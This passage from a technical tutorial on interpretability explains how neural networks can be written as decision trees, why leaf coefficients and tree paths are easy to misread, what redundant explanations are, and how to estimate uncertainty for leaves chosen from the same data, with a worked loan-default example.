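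Aytekin's simplest example is a network trained to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden units, whose slope changes at zero without becoming flat, so the tree has 16 leaves. Many of them are impossible to reach. For example, an input below −1.16 is certainly also below 0.32, so a path that requires the first but not the second is empty. Removing such paths leaves five leaves:

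| Range of x | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The table shows some of the network's faults. The network's pieces are not symmetrical around zero, although x² is. Its output at x = 0.11 is about −0.23, even though a square cannot be negative. Outside the training range, the output continues in a straight line while x² curves away from it.

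Aytekin's title covers all neural networks, but the trees are finite only if the activation functions are piecewise linear. A smooth activation function would need infinitely many branches, which Aytekin admits might not be useful. Villani and McBurney show that multiplying the outputs of two layers produces higher-order terms instead of linear functions. Attention in language models involves such multiplications, so the exact tree with linear leaves is not available for the models that ProxySPEX explains.

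### Counting the regions

The number of leaves depends on how many on/off patterns can actually occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the regions are the areas between these lines. *Response regions* can be counted by adding one line at a time, as in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013). A new line crosses each of the m existing lines at most once. The crossings divide it into at most m + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Ten lines therefore create at most

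1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions

although ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula for one layer of n units and p inputs. The maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, j) for j from 0 to p, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n units.

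| Inputs | Maximum with 10 units | Maximum with 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 2,081 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 184 billion |
| 64 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Adding layers can increase the number of regions much faster than adding units to one layer. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer's effect to folding a sheet of paper. If a layer maps several regions to the same outputs, any boundary the next layer adds appears in all of them. With one input, a layer of two units can fold an interval in half. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, can divide the interval into 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21.

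These are maximums, and finding the actual number of regions in a particular network is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can count them exactly, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one region, that is, whether the network is non-linear.

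Researchers also disagree about what counts as a linear region, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature. One of their examples, a network with six hidden units, has seven on/off patterns but computes a function with only three linear pieces. Two of its patterns occur only along lines, which have no area, and others share the same linear function. A tree that tests every unit may therefore be much larger than the function requires.

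### Why an exact tree can be unreadable

Villani and McBurney write that the equivalent tree makes it possible to fully understand a network's overall behaviour, but that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. For a network of realistic size, this challenge prevents such an understanding. A million training cases can occupy at most a million regions, so almost all of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible regions in the table would contain no data. Many of the others might contain only one case, and so would not describe a group of similar cases as leaf C does for 40 applicants.

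The splits are also harder to read than those in an ordinary tree. A loan officer can check a condition like "low income", but an oblique split may involve hundreds of inputs, each with its own weight, and a path combines many of these splits. Even a small network's tree can be hard to read. For a network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, Aytekin's simplified tree has 39 parameters, compared with 15 in the network, and some of the tree's leaves contain no training data.

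The network is more compact than the equivalent tree because it reuses the same weights in many branches. *Locally Constant Networks* (Jaakkola and Lee) shows that M units can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Writing out the tree replaces the shared weights with a separate entry for every leaf.

Explaining one prediction requires only the region that contains it, so the size of the tree matters less. Villani and McBurney show that a variable's Shapley value is its slope in that region times its distance from the average, as long as replacing any set of variables with their averages keeps the input in the same region. The loan network violates this condition for an applicant in leaf C, because replacing both variables with their averages turns the unit off. The slopes of 0.50 and 0.40 would give 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25 for income and 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 for debt, but the correct values are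 0.23 and 0.22. Even though the slopes are exact, a linear function may not count as an explanation.

Exact trees are more useful for computer-aided verification than for human readers. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts networks that control simple simulated machines into trees that are used only for verification. The algorithm adds a split only if both answers are possible for the inputs that reach it, which keeps the number of nodes polynomial in the width of the network's layers. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for a car that has to climb a hill, and twice as fast for a cart that has to balance a pole.

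### A network designed for extracting a tree

Changing a network's design can make its boundaries easier to find. *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Deep Linearly Gated Network, in which one part controls the gates that turn units on or off and another calculates the output. The part that controls the gates has only linear layers, so each gate, even in the last layer, depends on a single weighted sum of the original inputs. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the boundary of a unit in a later layer can bend wherever an earlier unit switches.

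A second part of the network assigns a value to every path, where a path consists of one unit from each layer. The output is

f(x) = Σ (value of the path) × 1{all gates on the path are on}

This is a linear model in 0/1 variables, like the rule ensembles in the previous section, but with oblique conditions. A network with four layers of 20 units has 20⁴ = 160,000 paths, but they share the same 80 gates.

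Banerjee and colleagues tested whether training moves the gates towards the real boundaries in the data. They generated 30,000 cases with 100 inputs and labelled them with an oblique tree that had 15 splits. Each side of every split contained equal numbers of the two classes, so a greedy algorithm would have had no basis for choosing any of these splits. Before training, the gate closest to each split was almost at a right angle to it. After training, every split had at least one gate that nearly matched it, and 13 of the 80 gates were close to the root split.

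This clustering makes it possible to build a tree. The procedure trains a network, finds the largest cluster of gates and uses its centre as the first split. It then trains a new network on the data on each side of the split, and repeats these steps until a group is small or contains only one class. Each split comes directly from the parameters of a different network, so the tree is not an exact rewriting of any one network.

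The table shows the accuracy on three artificial data sets of this kind, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Inputs | CART | Random forest | ReLU network | Gated network | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.3% | 65.9% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 54.5% | 58.8% | 82.3% | 94.3% | 88.2% |
| 500 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 62.1% | 65.1% | 62.5% |

CART and random forests are at a disadvantage because they cannot make oblique splits. But two algorithms that search directly for oblique trees also did worse than the extracted tree, reaching at most 84.9%, 64.7% and 61.3%. The networks found splits that these algorithms missed, at least when the data had 20 or 100 inputs.

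An oblique tree generated the labels in all three data sets, so the test shows that the procedure can recover such a tree when one exists. On 20 real data sets, the gated network was about as accurate as a random forest, but Banerjee and colleagues did not report results for extracted trees. They also measured accuracy on the true labels instead of faithfulness to the network. They present the procedure as a demonstration that the network's parameters have a usable meaning, not as a new way to grow trees.

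## What a leaf's coefficient does and does not explain

With leaf A as the baseline, the loan tree is the equation

score = 0.10 + 0.10 × B + 0.50 × C

The equation is short and reproduces the tree exactly, but it is easy to misread. A loan officer would be wrong to treat 0.50 as the effect of a low income, to treat the conditions on a path as the reason for a decision, or to assume that a model must be understandable because it is linear, although each of these readings has some merit.

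### A difference between groups

The 0.50 is the score of leaf C minus the score of leaf A. In an ordinary regression, a coefficient describes a change in one variable while the others stay fixed. Here, the other variables are the other leaf indicators, not income and debt. Of the 100 applicants in leaf A, 40 have high debt and would move to leaf C if only their income fell. The other 60 would need both a lower income and more debt to move there.

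The effect of income on the score therefore depends on debt:

| Debt | Score with high income | Score with low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |

Since 60% of applicants have low debt, the average difference is 0.26, which is also the coefficient on low income in the first section's regression. Using 0.50 as the effect of income would be wrong for most applicants.

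Comparisons between leaves are harder to interpret in deep trees, where two leaves may differ in a dozen conditions. Leaves that share their last split, such as B and C, are an exception because they differ in only one condition, in this case debt.

The coefficients describe the model exactly. Changing one input and running the tree again gives the new score with no estimation error. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods for language models, relies on this property. It generates random decision trees over ten named fields, such as a film's release year, and trains language models to decide as the trees do. Each tree determines exactly which fields should matter, but *Pando* does not claim that the trained models contain a tree.

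People can also learn to read effects that differ between groups. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested plots that show a variable's effect under different conditions, much as the table above does for income. After standardized instructions, 25 participants, from novices to experts, answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. This result is encouraging, but the study was small and the warm-up questions were about an artificial model.

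These differences are not necessarily causal. Suppose that 28 of the 40 applicants in leaf C were seriously ill, which reduced their incomes and added to their bills, and that nobody with a high income was ill. If 21 of the 28 defaulted but only 3 of the other 12 did, the leaf's default rate is still 0.60. Among healthy applicants with high debt, though, the rate is 0.25 for low incomes and 0.10 for high incomes, so income would account for at most 0.15 of the 0.50 difference between the two income groups. A reader cannot see this from the tree because the data do not record illness.

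If an applicant in leaf C paid off the debt, their score would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, but their risk of default might not fall by the same amount.

### Conditions that a decision does not need

Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a score above 0.5. An applicant in leaf B has a low income and low debt, and the bank approves the loan. Low debt is enough for this decision, because the bank approves everyone with low debt, whatever their income. But the path to leaf B includes both conditions, so it can give the impression that both contributed.

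Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, make this idea precise. A set S of variables from a path is sufficient for a decision c if

for every input x: if x meets the path's conditions on the variables in S, then decision(x) = c

A sufficient set of variables is an abductive explanation if it is minimal, meaning that removing any variable makes it insufficient. A path is redundant if it tests variables that such an explanation leaves out. For leaf B, debt alone is sufficient and income alone is not, so the path is redundant.

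A contrastive explanation is instead a minimal set of variables whose change could reverse the decision. The table gives both kinds of explanation for individual applicants.

| Applicant | Decision | Path | Minimal reason | Change that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | Approve | High income | High income, or low debt | Income and debt |
| High income, high debt | Approve | High income | High income | Income |
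| Low income, low debt | Approve | Low income, low debt | Low debt | Debt |
| Low income, high debt | Refuse | Low income, high debt | Low income and high debt | Income, or debt |

Every abductive explanation contains at least one variable from every contrastive one. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision without changing the variables that supposedly guarantee it. In the first row, low debt is a valid reason even though the path to leaf A never tests debt. Izza and colleagues leave such reasons out of their path explanations because these reasons don't help explain the path.

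The threshold determines which condition is redundant. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.15, it refuses the applicants in leaf B. Their low income is then enough for the decision, and the debt condition is redundant.

The main reply to this criticism is that a condition can be redundant for the decision but not for the score. For example, applicants with low debt get a score of 0.20 if their income is low and 0.10 if it is high. When every leaf has a different score, no condition is redundant for the exact score, because no other leaf produces that score.

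Minimal reasons therefore cannot simply replace the leaves in the regression. Using "high income" and "low debt" as the variables gives

score = 0.48 − 0.26 × HighIncome − 0.20 × LowDebt

This is the additive model from the first section in a different coding, so it gets every group's default rate wrong. But with a threshold of 0.4, it makes the same decisions as the tree. The interaction therefore matters for estimating applicants' risk but not for deciding whom to approve.

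### Why the best tree can still have redundant paths

Splitting on debt first does not solve the problem. The path "high debt, high income" then leads to approval, although high income alone is enough. The bank approves anyone with a high income or low debt, and every tree for an "or" rule has a redundant path.

Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of yes/no conditions. Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of m conditions holds. Whichever condition the tree tests first, the answer is "yes" if it holds, and otherwise the same problem remains with m − 1 conditions. The longest path to "yes" therefore has m − 1 negative results followed by a positive one, and that last result alone is enough to guarantee the answer. With ten conditions, this path has ten tests, but its minimal reason contains only one.

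*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), an earlier paper by the same team, gives a similar result for rules made of pairs, such as "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄". One path can test every variable even though two are enough to determine the prediction.

This happens because leaves cannot overlap. The minimal reasons "high income" and "low debt" both apply to 60 applicants. A tree has to put these applicants in one leaf, so the other leaf needs an extra condition to exclude them. The lack of overlap also makes each coefficient in the leaf regression a simple average.

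A tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a minimal reason. Izza and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice, because non-overlapping minimal reasons would have to cover every class. An exclusive-or is one exception, since neither condition determines the class without the other. The pure interactions that greedy growing tends to miss are therefore among the few patterns a tree can represent without redundancy.

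Redundancy is hard to avoid in small trees. If a tree has three leaves and two classes, and its splits use different variables and both affect the decision, then one of its three paths always contains a condition it does not need. This is because the leaf directly below the root has the same class as one of the two deeper leaves, and that deeper leaf does not need the first condition.

### How often it happens, and the remedy

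Izza and colleagues measured redundancy on 67 public data sets using two tree-growing programs, the older ITI and Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce readable trees. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to six levels.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow a redundant path, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to remove the redundancy from a tree, average | 0.06 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

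The second row weights every possible combination of values equally, including ones that may never occur, so it does not show how many real cases are affected.

The trees behind these averages differ widely. With Interpretable AI, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant in a tree that rates cars, but none of the 61 paths were in a tree that recognizes handwritten digits. The number of classes may explain part of this difference. With ten digits, two leaves are less likely to share a class, so fewer conditions can be dropped.

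Algorithms that find optimal sparse trees, which balance accuracy against the number of leaves, can still produce paths with redundant tests. In four published trees from two such programs, between 55% and 75% of the paths had redundant tests. In one of these trees, which classifies tic-tac-toe positions, a path checks five squares, although an X in the top right and bottom right squares already guarantees the prediction. All 24 example trees that Izza and colleagues list from textbooks and articles also have redundant tests. In the first figure of the 1984 book on CART, two of the four paths have them.

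The minimal reasons for a long path can be much shorter than the path. In a tree for thyroid data, one path of length 40 had minimal reasons that used only five or six variables. Part of this difference may arise because path length counts every test, and a path can test the same variable several times.

To remove redundant variables from a path, the algorithm lets each variable in turn take any value and drops it if the tree still cannot reach a different decision. For leaf B, letting income vary leads only to leaves A and B, which both mean approval, so the algorithm drops income. Letting debt vary as well can lead to leaf C, which gives a different decision, so the algorithm keeps debt. The running time for one path is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of variables.

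But a path can have more than one minimal reason. One path of length 10 had 39, each with two to four variables. Which one the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tries the variables, and finding the one with the fewest variables is NP-hard. A bank could therefore choose a reason that leaves out a variable it would rather not mention.

The shortest explanation is not always the most useful. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for classifying mushrooms. One tests only whether a mushroom has no odour, while the other has about six tests on an average path. The one-test tree is easier to follow but shows almost nothing about how the other characteristics matter.

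### How well people follow trees and linear models

Izza and colleagues' criticism of trees assumes that readable means succinct, but the usual case for trees is broader. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) describes trees as modular, because people can interpret parts of them separately, and as simulable, because people can trace how they reach a decision. Trees also have an advantage when it comes to removing redundancy, since computing minimal reasons is hard for many other kinds of model.

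*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can trace these models. The 1,000 participants had to work out by hand what a model would predict for a given input, and then what it would predict after a small change to that input. Trees appeared as diagrams, while logistic regressions and small neural networks appeared as worksheets with the multiplications and additions laid out.

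In a study by Slack and colleagues, people handled trees and logistic regressions better than they handled neural networks, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. In the study's example, reaching a leaf five levels down takes 17 operations, and one ten levels down takes 32. The variables had names like "a" and "b", so the study tested whether people could carry out a calculation, not whether they understood its subject. Slack and colleagues present being able to do such tasks as a minimum requirement for a readable model.

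In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), a study with 231 online participants, people predicted an artificial agent's decisions more accurately with a tree than with a text description. A program also improved their accuracy, but by less.

Non-experts may not want to see the whole tree. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how ordinary users respond to explanations, some participants found trees logical. Others had trouble even with a tree of two variables and two levels, and some asked to see only the branch for their own case. For these users that branch is the explanation, so redundant conditions on it matter more than they would to an analyst who sees the whole tree.

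The evidence is less encouraging for linear models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used two or eight variables, and only some participants saw its coefficients. All versions made the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

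People who saw the two-variable model's coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, behind even people who saw none. Visible coefficients also made people less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments.

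These results probably apply more to rule ensembles and split features than to a single tree's leaf regression. A leaf regression may have many coefficients, but each prediction uses only one, so there is nothing to add up and the difficult part is finding the right leaf.

### Any classifier is linear in some features

The loan tree is linear only after an algorithm has turned income and debt into leaf indicators. A similar step makes any classifier linear. Give each of the 200 applicants an indicator that is 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. For any classifier f,

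f(x) = f(x₁) × 1{x is applicant 1} + … + f(x₂₀₀) × 1{x is applicant 200}

holds for all 200 applicants, where x₁ is the first applicant's data, and so on. The classifier could be a neural network with billions of parameters. The linear model would still reproduce its outputs exactly, with a faithfulness of R² = 1. As in the leaf regression, the columns are orthogonal and every coefficient is the average of its group, but now each group is one person. The model is just a list of 200 outputs. It gives every new applicant a score of 0, because none of the indicators applies.

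A different feature, the classifier's own score, also covers new applicants, because f(x) = 1 × f(x) for every input. This linear model has only one term, with a coefficient of 1, but a reader would have to understand the whole classifier to understand the feature.

Sudjianto claims that "every supervised model is fundamentally linear in the right representation space". As these examples show, this is true of any classifier, so it doesn't distinguish readable models from unreadable ones. Sudjianto adds, more informatively, that the real model is the feature map, the function that turns inputs into features. If so, the feature map is what we need to explain.

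The word "linear" has caused confusion for this reason. A reader of *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, a forum post about deep neural networks, objected that linear models cannot do what such networks do. The author replied that "linear" meant linear in a feature space, as with kernel machines, which are classifiers that compare inputs through constructed features. Both were right, because the reader meant linear in the original inputs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute to Klusowski a more careful version of the claim for trees, that they are linear in features learned from the outcomes.

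A linear form can be useful without being easy to interpret. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (ICML 2026) builds networks by placing a linear core between two learned, reversible functions. One converts inputs into the coordinates the core uses, and the other converts the results back. Standard linear algebra applies to the core, and the paper uses it to reduce an image generator's hundreds of steps to one. Explaining why the network produced a particular image still requires understanding the two functions.

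The choice of features can also change which variables seem to matter. In Sudjianto's vowel tree, the third sound frequency accounts for only 0.1% of the splitting importance. After Sudjianto added slopes within the leaves, the same frequency accounted for 32.5% of the importance of those slopes. It apparently helps to distinguish vowels within a leaf, even though it has little effect on which leaf a case reaches. The two versions rank cases about equally well, so an analyst who read only one could easily misjudge this variable.

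### Tests for readable features

A linear model over constructed features is only as readable as those features. They should be few, short, expressed in variables that people can name, and stable when the data change slightly. The 200 personal indicators are too many, and they don't refer to income or debt. The classifier's own score is a single feature, but nobody can state it briefly.

The table compares the loan tree with two larger models. Izza and colleagues grew the deep tree from data on traffic accidents. The ensemble is the earlier example of 500 trees with six levels each.

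| | Loan tree | Deep tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf indicators | 3 | At least 4,985 | Up to 32,000 |
| Conditions per leaf | 1 or 2 | Up to 60 | Up to 6 |

The loan tree easily passes the tests of number and length, and both of its variables have plain names. Its weakness is stability, since three additional defaults replaced two of its three leaves in an earlier example.

The deep tree has too many leaves to read as a whole, but explaining one decision requires only one path. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites five to nine conditions as the limit of what people can understand. In its tests, trees allowed up to 20 levels exceeded that limit and were less accurate than trees allowed at most four. Removing redundant conditions helps but may not be enough. Three paths in the traffic tree had lengths of 29, 42 and 48, and their minimal reasons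 still contained 9 to 14 variables.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its standard trees because tracing a path takes effort. More flexible splits can also keep a tree small. Upadhya and Cohen replace the single cut-off at each split with a curve, so one split can separate middle incomes from both low and high ones. In their simplest example, this reduces the tree from six splits to two.

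*Literati* (2026) searches for better trees of this kind. On a rice data set, its trees needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. The reader has fewer leaves to study but must understand a curve at every split. That may be a good trade if the curve is simple and follows a familiar variable such as income, but it would be a bad one if the curve jumped up and down many times.

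Each rule in the ensemble is short enough to read and uses named variables, but there are far too many rules. Summaries do not necessarily solve this. *Conceptual Views on Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2023) organizes the conditions in a random forest into a hierarchy of concepts, but all the resulting views were too large for people to understand directly. Extracting ten rules from an ensemble produces a short list of readable features, but the rules overlap. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other rules are in the list, and a reader has to consider all ten together.

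## Uncertainty when the leaves were chosen from the same data

Leaf C's score of 0.60 is an estimate from 40 applicants, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples. For a default rate p in a leaf of n applicants, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is √(0.6 × 0.4/40) = 0.077 for leaf C. Regression software reports about the same figure if the analyst allows the variance to differ between leaves, and 0.060 if not. With a standard error of 0.077, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.75. Such intervals should contain the true rate in 95% of samples.

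The formula would be correct if the bank had decided to study low-income applicants with high debt before looking at the outcomes. But CART picked this group because its outcomes stood out, which may be partly due to chance. The printed standard error is too small because it does not account for this selection.

### How a search turns noise into leaves

Suppose the bank has 20 independent yes/no variables, all unrelated to default. Each has a 5% chance of showing a gap in default rates that looks significant at the 5% level, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If every variable divides the data in half, CART splits on the one with the most significant gap. With 200 applicants and an overall default rate of 0.23, the median gap between the two resulting leaves would be about 0.13, although their true rates are the same.

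For a single split of this kind, a significance threshold of 0.26% would bring the error rate back to 5%. Algorithms that fit real trees compare many more splits, because numerical variables have many possible cut-offs and the algorithm searches again within each new group.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, grew trees on simulated data. When the data were pure noise, ordinary 90% intervals for a group's average contained the true value only 35.8% of the time. This coverage was 88.7% with a medium effect and 91.0% with a strong one. A strong effect almost determines the split in advance, so searching for the split in the same data does little to distort the coverage.

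The problem is worse further down the tree. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) simulated data sets with 200 cases, ten variables and effects of various sizes. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value. Its last two columns are for remedies explained below.

| Level of the split | Group average, ordinary interval | Gap between the two groups, ordinary interval | Gap, half the data held out | Gap, selective interval |
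|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 83.4% | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 64.5% | 41.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 55.0% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

Resampling the data does not necessarily correct the intervals. One published method widens them by an amount estimated from bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement from the original data. On pure noise, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 54% to 75% of the time. A bootstrap sample reuses the original cases, so groups that stand out in it by chance tend to stand out in the original data too.

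### Honest estimation

Honest trees avoid this problem by choosing the leaves with one part of the data and estimating their averages with another. The held-out outcomes did not influence the choice of leaves, so the ordinary formulas are valid. This works for yes/no outcomes and however the tree is chosen, even by eye. Tan and colleagues take the definition of honest trees from a 2016 paper by Susan Athey and Guido Imbens.

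Splitting the data leaves less for each task. If the bank holds out half of its applicants, about 20 of them will be in leaf C. The standard error rises from 0.077 to 0.110, and the 95% interval widens to about 0.39 to 0.81. The tree itself is also less reliable, because the algorithm chooses it using only 100 applicants.

Holding out less data leaves more for growing the tree, but some leaves may then have no held-out cases. With 20 held-out applicants, a leaf that covers 5% of the population has a 36% chance of getting none of them, in which case its rate can't be estimated from the held-out data. Empty leaves partly explain why the coverage of the held-out intervals in the table falls short of 95%, since Neufeld and colleagues counted empty groups as failures. They also measured coverage of the average for all 200 cases, whereas the intervals are designed for the held-out cases.

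### Conditioning on the chosen tree

Selective inference uses all the data for both tasks and corrects for the search. The method in *Tree-Values* compares the observed data only with data that would have produced the same leaves. For the gap between leaves B and C, it works as follows:

1. Vary the gap while keeping everything else fixed. If C's rate goes up, B's goes down, so that the average for all low-income applicants stays at 0.36.
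2. Find the gaps for which CART would still produce these two leaves. With a gap of g, splitting on debt first would reduce the variance by 0.06g², compared with 0.0169 for income. Debt would therefore become the first split if the gap were larger than 0.53 in either direction.
3. Compare the observed gap of 0.40 with a normal distribution restricted to values between −0.53 and 0.53.

If we treat the outcomes as roughly normal with the same variance in every leaf, the ordinary 95% interval for the gap is 0.25 to 0.55. The selective interval is 0.25 to 0.60. Its upper end is higher because a sample with a gap above 0.53 would have led to a different tree, so the observed gap may understate the true gap when the true gap is large.

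The correction can be very large when two splits are almost tied, and the resulting interval, though valid, may be too wide to be useful. If the observed gap had been 0.52, the upper end of the interval would have been above 2, even though a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The simulations in *Tree-Values* also produced extremely wide intervals when small changes in the data could change the tree.

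Neufeld and colleagues applied their selective test to a study of how much people eat in a day. CART's first split separated participants with a hunger score below 1.8 from the rest. A different tree-growing method, which tests for a linear relationship before each split, gave this split a p-value below 0.001, while the selective test gave 0.44. Food intake seems to rise with hunger, but there is little evidence that the groups on either side of 1.8 differ. A reader of the tree would probably want to know the selective test's result, because the leaves describe those groups.

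### Adding noise to the search

Two newer approaches add random noise. The first, data thinning, splits each outcome into two parts instead of splitting the cases into two sets. For a normal outcome y with known variance σ², the analyst draws normal noise with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ². The first part is εy plus the noise, and the second is y minus the first part. The two parts are independent, so the analyst can use the first to choose the leaves, then divide the second by 1 − ε and use it to estimate the leaf averages. Every case contributes to both steps, so no leaf ends up empty.

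Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, instead add noise to the score of each candidate split. Their method estimates the leaf averages from all the original outcomes and corrects for the probability that the noisy search would choose these splits. Near-ties between candidate splits cause fewer problems because, with the added noise, this probability changes gradually as the data change.

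In their simulations, selective inference, a version of data thinning and randomized trees all achieved roughly the intended 90% coverage. In one comparison where the trees predicted about equally well, the intervals from thinning were almost twice as wide as those from randomized trees. The team also applied the methods to data from patients awaiting mental health care, using 21 variables to predict their depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, six weeks later. The table shows the average width of the intervals for the leaves.

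| Method | 150 patients | 225 patients | 300 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective inference | 12.6 | 80.5 | 20.5 |
| Data thinning | 10.7 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| Randomized tree | 9.1 | 12.4 | 9.3 |

An interval 80.5 points wide is useless on a 27-point scale. Even the randomized tree's 9.3-point interval covers a third of the scale, enough to span several of the usual severity categories.

These methods are less suitable for classifiers. According to Neufeld and colleagues, it is impossible to thin a single yes/no outcome. The theory behind the other two methods assumes normal outcomes, and Bakshi and colleagues leave classification trees to future work. Simulations in *Tree-Values* suggest that its tests remain approximately valid for some non-normal outcomes. Still, a bank that wants reliable intervals for default rates would be safest with an honest tree.

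### When the leaves change but the predictions barely do

A valid interval for leaf C does not show whether the algorithm would find leaf C again. In the earlier example, three additional defaults changed the loan tree's first split from income to debt. If the bank drew new outcomes for its 200 applicants from the default rates in the loan table, a normal approximation gives debt an 18% chance of becoming the first split. With half as many applicants, the chance would be 26%.

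The predictions depend much less on the first split. On the original data, the three-leaf tree that splits on debt first lacks leaves A and B, but no score changes by more than 0.05, and R² falls only from 0.204 to 0.195.

*Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of ordinary trees with "artificial representative trees", single trees designed to represent a whole random forest. Over 20 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the ordinary trees varied much more than the representative trees in which variables they used, but their predictions were about equally stable. The ordinary trees always used the two variables most common in the forest and never the two least common. Most of the variation came from the variables in between.

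The lower parts of a tree tend to be the least stable because they depend on less data. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) notes that changing the sample size can alter them. Requiring more cases per leaf limits this instability by keeping the tree smaller.

Predictions are not always stable, however. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, divides the variance of a person's predicted risk into two parts:

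variance of the prediction = average of p(1 − p)/n + variance due to changes in the tree

The first part is the square of the usual standard error, which is 0.006 for leaf C. In some of the credit-risk data sets Cavus tested, the second part was more than 15 times as large as the first. At that ratio, the true standard error would be at least four times the printed one. The division into two parts is approximate because the formula for the first part treats the leaves as fixed in advance.

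In the loan example, the second part is small. For applicants with low income and low debt, switching between scores of 0.20 and 0.15 adds a variance of about 0.0004, compared with 0.0027 from the usual formula. The bank cannot assume this holds for other data, but it can check by regrowing the tree on many resampled data sets.

If the predictions barely change, the bank can report an applicant's score and its range across the trees. It can also report how often a variable or a leaf recurs, and the default rates of groups it defined without looking at the outcomes. It should not present the order of the splits, or the coefficient of a leaf that appears in only some of the trees, as a finding about borrowers. The same applies to a rule the lasso picks from several near-duplicates.

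### Uncertain leaf values in a fixed tree

People sometimes have a good reason to keep a tree as it is. For example, doctors who have learned to use a tree may not want a new one whenever more data arrive. Even when the tree is fixed, its leaf values are uncertain, and so are any explanations based on them. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty through to Shapley values.

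The calculation is simple because a tree's output is linear in its leaf values. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between average outputs, so it is linear in the leaf values too. For an applicant in leaf C, with the original population as background data, the attributions are

income = −0.50a + 0.15b + 0.35c

debt = −0.45b + 0.45c

where a, b and c are the scores of leaves A, B and C. With scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, these give the 0.19 and 0.18 found earlier. The weights depend on the splits and the background data, but not on the leaf values.

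Zhu and colleagues then imagine adding a few cases with unknown outcomes. If m new applicants join a leaf with n defaults among N applicants, its default rate must lie between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m). Two new applicants in leaf C would give a range of 0.571 to 0.619. The analyst chooses only the total number of new cases, and the algorithm finds the worst way to distribute them among the leaves. It finds the exact solution by adding cases one at a time to the leaf where the next case has the largest effect, since each further case in a leaf matters less than the one before.

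With two new applicants, the income attribution ranges from 0.180 to 0.197 and the debt attribution from 0.167 to 0.189. These ranges overlap, which seems to suggest that debt could overtake income. But the extremes occur for different leaf values, so it is better to look at the difference directly:

income − debt = −0.50a + 0.60b − 0.10c = 0.01

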